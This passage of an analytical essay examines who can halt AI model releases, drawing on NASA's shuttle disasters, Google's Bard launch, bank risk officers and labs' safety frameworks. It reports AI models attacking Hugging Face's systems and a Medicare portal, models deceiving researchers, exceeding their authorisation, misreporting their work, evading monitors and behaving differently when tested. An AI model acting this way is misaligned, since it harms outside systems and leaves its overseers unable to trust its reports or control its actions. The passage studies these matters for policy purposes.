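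Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, concludes from the experiments that people who can't quantify a concern should stress its magnitude. A tester who doesn't know how often a model will encourage a delusion can still describe what might happen to the person who has it.

A lab shouldn't ignore a concern until the tester has done all this work, because people often sense that something is wrong before they can say what it is. It would be better for testers to report unease early, with whatever examples they have, and for the lab to give them the time and help to turn that unease into a test before the release decision.

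### Specific warnings before Google's Bard launch

Precise warnings can fail too. In early 2023 Google was hurrying to answer ChatGPT with its own chatbot, Bard, and asked employees to try it. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Insurance Journal, reports that one employee called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message, viewed by nearly 7,000 people, that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it.

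The next month, according to people familiar with the matter, Google's head of AI governance, Jen Gennai, overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Google then released Bard as an "experiment".

Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who judged that a limited experimental launch was appropriate with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

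If Gennai's account is right, the warning reached the people deciding on the launch and may have affected its terms, though not whether it happened. Employees accuse her of removing the warning's conclusion before passing it on. Both accounts are consistent with her forwarding a list of risks, since a list can leave out the reviewers' judgment that the product isn't ready. The comments about planes and diving were much more specific than "slightly off", and anyone at Google could have checked them by asking Bard the same questions. But employees said Google's leaders had already decided that the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an experiment. A better-written report wouldn't have changed that view.

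### What became of OpenAI's promises

In July 2025 Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The next month OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October OpenAI published results from new tests for unhealthy emotional reliance and for responses to mental health problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

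OpenAI's testing had expanded by September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes multi-turn simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, along with several tests for deception. It also describes evaluations that could block even internal use of the model. OpenAI introduced these internal-use checks because of the model's hacking ability and after its earlier models had attacked outside systems, so the checks are not clear evidence that OpenAI was keeping its May 2025 promise.

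A model's behavior can now stop a launch at OpenAI. The company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model reportedly tried to deceive researchers (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Outsiders would have a harder time checking OpenAI's promise to block a launch on qualitative signals alone, since the public might never hear about an update held back because a few testers felt uneasy.

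## Deciding who can stop a release

In January 2003, NASA engineers wanted photographs that might have shown whether the shuttle Columbia could return safely. The managers running the flight decided whether to get them. The main source on this decision is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report.

### Columbia's missing photographs

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on January 16, a piece of foam the size of a suitcase broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Film of the launch showed the impact but not the damage. Engineers hoped the Defense Department could photograph the wing in orbit. The Board counted three requests for such images during the flight and eight other missed opportunities to learn more.

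The requests for pictures went through informal channels. On the sixth day of the flight, Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed a manager in his own engineering department. The next day another manager, Wayne Hale, called the Defense Department, which began looking for a suitable camera. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked who had a "requirement" for the pictures, found nobody who did, and had the request withdrawn. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without destroying one, and Ham doubted that NASA could do much about serious damage.

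The engineers could not prove that they needed photographs without having the photographs, so they used a computer model instead. The foam was about 400 times larger by volume than the debris in the tests on which the model was based. The model predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but it had overestimated damage before, so the engineers discounted the result. They concluded that the shuttle could probably land safely, and managers passed this conclusion upward with less and less mention of the engineers' doubts about the analysis. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board.

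The Board observed that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when NASA normally required proof that it was safe. Lund had described the same reversal at Thiokol 17 years earlier. NASA worked out for the Board what it could have done if it had known about the damage early, and judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible. Photographs might not have saved the crew, but taking them required so little effort compared with the loss of a shuttle and its crew that even a small chance of rescue justified asking for them.

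### A technical authority

The Board traced part of the problem to the shuttle program's control over its own rules, which let the people responsible for schedule and cost also waive technical requirements. It recommended an independent technical authority that would set the technical standards, have sole power to grant waivers, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. The authority would have no responsibility for schedule or cost, and NASA headquarters would fund it directly. Under such a system, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint, as he did six times.

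NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who appointed senior engineers to exercise it in their specialties. In 2006 NASA adopted the arrangement it still broadly uses, in which technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health work alongside projects at its centers but are funded separately and report to people outside the projects. They know the work better than a distant office would, although their center directors also have a stake in the projects. A manager who wants to depart from a standard needs their agreement, and disputes can go up to NASA's administrator through a formal dissent procedure.

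An early test came in June 2006, at the review before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" because foam might still come off part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overrode them. He reasoned that the foam was a greater danger to the shuttle than to the crew, who could shelter on the space station if an inspection in orbit revealed damage. The shuttle launched on July 4 and returned safely.

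A safe return doesn't show that Griffin was right, any more than the flights before Challenger showed that the O-rings were sound. But in 1986 Aldrich never learned that engineers had objected, whereas in 2006 the objectors put their names to a recommendation, and Griffin gave a reason for overriding it and took responsibility for the decision.

The 22 shuttle flights without a loss after Columbia are weak evidence that the technical authority worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate there was a 67% chance of 22 safe flights in a row. NASA had also redesigned the tank and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit, which could explain any improvement.

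### Who decides at three labs

An AI lab's safety framework is its equivalent of NASA's technical standards. It is a published set of rules for when test results require a halt or particular safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches "High" capability in any of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development.

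A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the evidence and can recommend approving the release, running more tests, or strengthening protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board can reverse that decision. In April 2025, the board committee that oversees these decisions had an outside chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and Altman no longer sat on it. But *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025) pointed out that the framework did not name the advisory group's members. The group can advise against a release, but unlike NASA's technical authorities, it can't withhold a required approval.

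Before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium" risk, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) recounts. That rule was closer to the present one than it sounds, because the old risk score already took safeguards into account. A dangerous model with strong enough protections could pass under either. OpenAI (2026) added a second framework in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, but kept the existing one as the foundation. In August it said it was rewriting the existing one too, though it was still applying the High and Critical thresholds in November.

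Anthropic, which makes Claude, used to have the firmest commitment to stop. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company said it would pause if a model became dangerously capable before the matching safeguards were ready. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Anthropic walked back that pledge in February 2026. The new version of the policy relies more on published safety plans and regular reports that assess the overall risk from its models. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to proceed. They had to share any decision to deploy, the evidence and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

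Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Early-warning tests are supposed to raise an alert before a model reaches one. Staff then prepare a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate before general release.

| | OpenAI (2025 framework) | Anthropic (2024 and 2026 policies) | Google DeepMind (2025 framework) |
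|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | High or Critical capability | Capability thresholds, and since 2026 an overall risk assessment | An alert, then a Critical Capability Level |
| Who makes the case or recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the risk assessment | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2024) | Corporate governance body |
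| Who hears of it or can reverse it | Board can reverse | Board and trust receive the decision (2024) | Not specified |

None of these rules requires a lab to tell the public each time a decision-maker rejects a recommendation. OpenAI keeps an internal record of what the advisory group recommended and why, and employees can ask for a summary. Outsiders therefore have no reliable way to learn of a disagreement like the one between Griffin and his two officers.

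### Thresholds and judgment

A lab can set a threshold before anyone knows which product will cross it or how much money will depend on the result. People who decide case by case already know what a halt will cost, so they lack this protection from commercial pressure. But they can respond to dangers that nobody anticipated. A cyber threshold would not have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o, and a rule tied to one test may stop a harmless model that scores well on it.

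How firmly a threshold holds also depends on how it is worded and who is in charge of it. NASA's managers had a numerical limit for O-ring erosion, but when a ring exceeded it, they explained why the limit didn't apply. OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems without human help, or can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The definition gives no number, so someone must decide how many systems count as "many".

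A score would not have removed the need for judgment. In testing, the model that OpenAI released as GPT-6 Astra got a perfect result on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company suspected the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Someone applying a fixed pass mark to the first test could have reached the right conclusion from a score that training data may have inflated.

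Thresholds work best for stopping work automatically, and human judgment works best for deciding whether it is safe to resume. The builders then have to justify restarting, instead of the testers having to justify the stop. A rule requiring photographs after any large debris strike would have spared Columbia's engineers the search for someone with a "requirement" for the images.

Even a strict review process can't stop a product that is released without going through it. In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 there, then confirmed that small tests had mixed in results from an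 early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the tests. That would be a second failure, and a stricter standard for approving models would not have prevented either one. A lab could catch the first kind of failure by regularly comparing the models in use outside the company with its list of approved models.

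### The pause over Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The preliminary evidence consisted of internal tests from the previous few days and experts' assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused all Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

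The phrase "cannot rule out" put the burden of proof on those claiming the system was safe, as the Columbia Board had wanted. OpenAI imposed the precautions before its testers had shown that Astra was dangerous. The testers showed this later in the month, when Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

Eleven days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The extra monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves. Many projects had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems.

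OpenAI's rules partly explain this. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI reached its conclusion on the night of August 6 and announced the restrictions the next day. Without a written threshold, executives could have spent that time arguing about whether the results called for any response.

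But the framework can't explain everything OpenAI stopped. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately paused runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, weeks before it had the Astra results. It later attributed the two-week training pause to that incident as well. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. That is probably true of the measures specific to Astra, but the breach came first and had effects of its own.

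OpenAI's earlier monitoring had not covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools. This gap resembles the one that the two employees had warned executives about months before. OpenAI closed the gap in its monitoring after its models had attacked another company.

But public incidents alone don't force a lab to slow down. Anthropic also found that its models had breached real systems during tests, yet in August it insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The comparison suggests that OpenAI's Astra finding, or the written rule attached to it, made a difference, though it isn't conclusive because the two companies' incidents and models differed.

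OpenAI already had GPT-5.6 Sol on the market, which may have helped too, because delaying Astra did not leave the company without a leading model. The delay was also short. OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28, said on September 1 that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and released the model on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. The adverse evidence changed Astra's release date, its protections, and who could use its most advanced hacking abilities, which only a few partners received at first, as Fortune (2026) reported.

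The decision to go ahead depended heavily on judgment, because no formula determines how small the danger must be to count as "sufficiently" minimized. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. The real danger was smaller because OpenAI had other layers of protection, including classifiers that look for abuse.

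Another test imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to. Monitoring was one of the three main safeguards, so this was evidence against releasing the model. OpenAI released it anyway, arguing that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules in the first place.

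That argument is reasonable if the tests of Astra's behavior are trustworthy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that they are. He writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6 Astra was already very good at noticing when it was being tested, sometimes without mentioning it. A model that notices may behave better in a test than in use, and OpenAI's second safeguard against that was the monitoring, which had become weaker.

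### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called off the October launch of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to handle harder tasks with less human help. The new model was less lazy than its predecessor, but according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, it fell short in staying within its authorization and in telling users what it had done (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Kanchwala (2026) adds, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on evaluations of both behaviors.

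These faults are more serious together than separately. If an agent deletes files without permission, the user can restore them as long as the agent reports the deletion, but nobody will know to check for missing files if it reports that it only tidied a folder.

Jain said that the model had not met "the bar", which suggests a rule, but the published framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, not for honesty or staying within authorization. The framework is still indirectly relevant, because OpenAI counts a model's own good behavior among the safeguards that a Critical cyber model needs. That safeguard weakens if a model exceeds its authorization more often, but somebody still had to decide how much weakening was too much.

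Worse results on these measures did not automatically stop other releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after finding that it went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely, according to the system card, which describes the model's safety tests. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra, and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. According to Mowshowitz, that model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

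The same standard may explain all three decisions. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse in two respects, while each of the others had one reported decline, and its failures may also have been much larger. Its scores would show whether they were. If GPT-6.1 Astra misreported 6% of its tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 2%, for example, the different decisions would make sense. If the rates were about the same, something other than the test results must have changed.

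Recent incidents may have led OpenAI to apply a stricter standard for release. Stanciuc notes that an OpenAI agent had gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. After two such cases, OpenAI would have had difficulty publicly defending a model that was more inclined to exceed its authorization. Altman had also just joined a call for slower AI development. But the Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation first, and OpenAI confirmed it afterward. A company that cancelled a model mainly to look responsible would probably have announced it, though Jain's statement to the Journal shows that OpenAI was willing to explain itself once asked.

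OpenAI also gave up little by cancelling. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and Gangwar reported that OpenAI had released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the news broke. Four weeks later it launched GPT-6.1 Terra, which Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents*, describes as faster and half the price. GPT-6.2 Astra came three weeks after that. Customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks past the planned October launch for a better Astra.

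The failed tests seem to have been necessary for the decision, since OpenAI had little other reason to abandon a finished model just before its developer conference. The incidents and the available substitutes probably made it easier to act on the results, and we can't tell from one decision whether the tests alone would have been enough. Acting on the same failures would be harder if OpenAI had no recent release to sell and a competitor had just overtaken it.

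### Reading a record of delays

OpenAI had made similar decisions before these two. In July 2025 Altman postponed the company's open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, for more safety tests. It was the model's second delay, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). Extra caution made sense because a lab can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

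Suppose another lab has made 20 releases and never delayed one over safety. If its true rate of delay is *d*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *d*)^20. That chance falls to 5% when *d* is about 14%, so the record is compatible with any rate from zero to roughly 14%. The lab would need 59 releases without a delay to lower that upper limit to 5%.

In the made-up lab from the beginning, testers flagged 135 of every 1,000 releases, 40 of them correctly. If the lab delayed every flagged release, it would have only about a 6% chance of getting through 20 releases without a delay. If it could somehow delay only the correctly flagged ones, the chance would be 44%. Twenty releases without a delay are therefore decent evidence that the lab doesn't act on every flag, but little evidence of whether it acts on the right ones.

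Such a record could mean that reviewers would let any model through, but it also has at least three innocent or partly innocent explanations: the models may be sound, the builders may fix faults before the final review, or the tests may be too weak to find anything. Early fixes are becoming a more likely explanation at OpenAI, because a model that fails the new checks before internal use would never appear in a count of delayed releases. Each explanation would leave different evidence in a lab's internal records.

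| Explanation | Tests during development | Final review | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound models | Few failures | Few objections | Few serious faults |
| Faults fixed earlier | Failures, then fixes and clean retests | Few objections | Few serious faults |
| Weak tests | Few failures | Few objections | Serious faults that nobody had reported |
| A gate that never closes | Failures that remain unfixed | Objections, then release anyway | Serious faults that testers had reported |

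To tell these apart, an outside reviewer would need a list of every model the lab planned to release, including abandoned ones, with the original launch dates. The list should also give each test result, the threshold in force when the test began, the recommendation, the decision and the reason for any override. The reviewer would need the original dates because a lab that postpones a launch before announcing it leaves no public trace of the delay. The reasons matter because a lab can also blame safety for a delay caused by a shortage of computing power.

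A lab could also test its review process directly by training a model to misreport its work and sending it through the normal process without telling the reviewers. If the process catches 80% of such models, it would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time, so the lab would learn more about the process from three straight misses than from 20 ordinary releases.

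## The cost of delay and the incentives of those who decide

OpenAI gave up little by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had other new models to sell. Usually a lab that waits immediately loses revenue, customers and perhaps its lead over competitors. If the warning was right, much of the harm from going ahead falls on other people, such as users or the owners of systems that a model attacks.

### Splitting the costs and the losses

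The earlier rule, that delay is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*, counts everybody's costs and losses. Someone who bears a share *a* of the cost of delay and a share *b* of the loss gains from waiting only when

*p* > (*a*/*b*) × (*C*/*L*).

A lab that bears the whole cost of delay but only a tenth of the loss from any harm will need the probability of harm to be ten times as high before it stops as a lab that bears the whole of both.

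Suppose again that a delay costs $5 million and a faulty release does $100 million of damage, of which the made-up lab bears $10 million. For everyone combined, a delay is worthwhile if its chance of averting the damage is above 5%, but for the lab that chance has to be above 50%. A flag from the lab's testers meant a 30% chance of a fault, so executives who counted only the lab's own money would override every flag. Delaying all 135 flagged releases would cost the lab $675 million and save it only $400 million. If each delay cost more than $10 million, the executives would have no financial reason to wait even if they were certain the testers were right.

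A company can't lose more than it is worth, so once the harm exceeds that amount, the share the company bears shrinks as the harm grows. A hypothetical lab worth $100 billion would bear at most a tenth of a $1 trillion catastrophe. A lab can also lose more from a delay than society does. If customers buy a competitor's model in the meantime, the lab loses those sales but the customers lose little.

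Testers can also have reason to be too cautious, if they will be blamed for a missed fault but not thanked for a prompt launch. When a useful model comes late, some of the harm falls on users.

Making labs pay for more of the harm would lower their threshold for stopping. In the example, a lab that bore half the loss would stop at 10% instead of 50%. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued in September 2026 that product liability, rather than a system of government approvals, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Europe's strict liability rules, under which a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if it wasn't careless, start on December 9. Liability works best for harms that victims can trace to a model and that the company can afford to pay for. It does much less to prevent a catastrophe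 that would bankrupt the company anyway.

### Risk officers at banks

Banks have a similar problem, since the people who profit from a risky trade may not bear the loss. Many banks employ a chief risk officer to restrain them. The best evidence that the officer's standing matters comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010), which uses hand-collected data on the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks).

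Ellul and Yerramilli combined this information into an index of how strong and independent each company's risk managers were. A company scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and was paid a lot relative to the chief executive. They treated relative pay as a sign of influence, because a bank can appoint a risk officer without giving that person any power. The index also covered the board's risk committee, including its members' experience in finance and how often it met.

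Companies with high scores in 2006, before the financial crisis, held fewer mortgage securities without government backing and traded fewer derivatives off their balance sheets. They also had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. In the later Journal of Finance version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which covers 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses afterward and a higher return on assets.

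A cautious bank may both choose a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks, so the officer may not be the reason it takes fewer. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference in caution. They also adjusted for size, profitability and how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance, and tested whether past risk-taking explained later changes in risk controls. But a board that becomes more cautious one year might promote its risk officer and cut its risks at the same time, and these methods can't fully separate the officer's effect from the board's. The study is good evidence that banks with powerful risk officers fared better, but it gives less support to the idea that promoting the risk officer would make a reckless bank safe.

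A lab could apply the finding by giving its head of safety the same rank and pay as its head of product. It should also look at what the pay depends on, which the index left out. A well-paid head of safety whose wealth is mostly company shares has the same reason to dislike a delay as the builders do.

### Investors and staff shares

Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *With $7 trillion on the line*, that the race between labs, companies and countries may be incompatible with safety. Labs commonly pay staff partly in shares, so a delay that investors dislike can also cost employees money. This pressure has been more visible at Anthropic since its shares began trading publicly on November 19, 2026.

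However, investors don't always punish delay. On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model and would wait before using new models to improve later ones. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. An employee with 10,000 shares would have gained about $73,000 that morning. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the shares may have been recovering anyway, since they had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before.

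Caution can also help a lab hire. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the firms they turned down. He says those firms then take more interest in the practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei is well placed to have seen this, but he also has an obvious interest in people believing it.

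### Rules that depend on competitors

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief in the industry that progress may soon have to slow, but that any lab slowing down alone would put itself at a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

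Suppose two labs each have a risky model ready. If both delay, each loses $1 billion. If only one delays, it loses $5 billion as customers leave, and its rival gains $4 billion. Every release also does $3 billion of expected damage to each lab, through lawsuits and lost public trust. One lab's results, in billions of dollars, are then:

| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab delays** | −1 | −8 |
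| **Lab releases** | +1 | −6 |

Releasing is better for the lab in both columns, so both labs release and lose $6 billion each, when they could have lost $1 billion each. The dilemma disappears if each release would do more than $5 billion of damage to each lab, because delay is then better in both columns. Besides an agreement to wait, making a lab bear more of the harm it causes could therefore also solve the problem.

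Some safety frameworks let a developer relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system first. OpenAI's 2025 framework permits this when the competitor's system lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar provision in a footnote.

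These clauses have a reasonable basis, because a delay is only as valuable as the harm it prevents. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, withholding a new model might reduce the chance of an attack by 3 percentage points instead of 30. But this argument doesn't apply to damage done by a lab's own agents. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would have been just as harmful however careless a competitor had been. There is also a conflict of interest, because the lab that decides whether a clause's conditions are met would profit from using it.

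### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic pledged in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. The safety goals it now publishes are not binding.

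Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Anthropic also complained that the federal government had moved slowly on AI safety, and that one company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models by itself. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which judged the strongest level of protection against model theft "currently not possible".

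Anthropic also gave a competitive reason. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

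Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. The Wall Street Journal attributed the policy change to competitive pressure, an explanation Mowshowitz considers oversimplified but not wrong.

The critics have a good point about timing. Anthropic rewrote its rules as it was becoming clear what it would lose by halting, which gave up the main advantage of setting thresholds early. In its favor, it announced and explained the change before reaching the higher levels, which NASA's managers did not do with their O-ring limit.

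Anthropic's own account of what had worked also supports the old approach. The company says that making safeguards a condition of launch led it to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Under that rule, builders who neglected a safeguard risked delaying their own launch. If they miss a nonbinding goal, the company has to admit it publicly, but the launch can go ahead.

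Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. It would then wait until it could argue strongly that the catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors could make such an argument and it has not yet matched their protections. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to release would be greatest. Both require good evidence about competitors, so Anthropic is free to proceed when it is unsure about them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases as well.

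### Calls for everyone to slow down

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number later reached 1,324, and Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. The signers wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

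The employees gave up little by signing, so the statement doesn't show how much they would give up for safety. It is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, in which people who would refuse to slow down alone may sincerely want everyone to slow down together. The government could already delay individual models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6.

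By September, Pachocki was warning that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. In November, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Many employees no longer believed the labs could safely release their strongest internal models, and some wanted to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones.

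An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to the delayed training of a recent model. The spokesperson also objected that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The objection is fair, because unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. A lab may also give up less than it seems to by withholding a model from the public, because it can still use the model for its own research.

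Mills doesn't say how many employees disagree with these sources, but the sources' willingness to talk is still some evidence for their claims. Employees who own shares have a financial reason not to suggest that their company's best models may never reach the market.

At the end of November, Amodei proposed legislation to change the incentives for every lab at once. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would place outside evaluators at the companies. A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. He opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

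Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait of its own, which may grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose, as one would expect from a company that can't be sure its competitors will wait too. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January to address safety and security concerns (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

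Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, for example by backing rules that large companies can afford and newcomers can't. If audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.2% of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and 20% from one that earns $100 million. The objection is serious, but lawmakers could answer much of it by exempting small developers, and Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens. A waiting period also favors the leading lab less clearly than an audit requirement does, because it gives competitors time to catch up. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic, although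 leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft called for limits of their own at about the same time.

### Why organizations abandon AI systems

Organizations do stop AI projects, often for reasons other than the danger to outsiders. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) examined 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents and 12 more that AI practitioners described in a survey, and recorded every factor behind each decision to stop.

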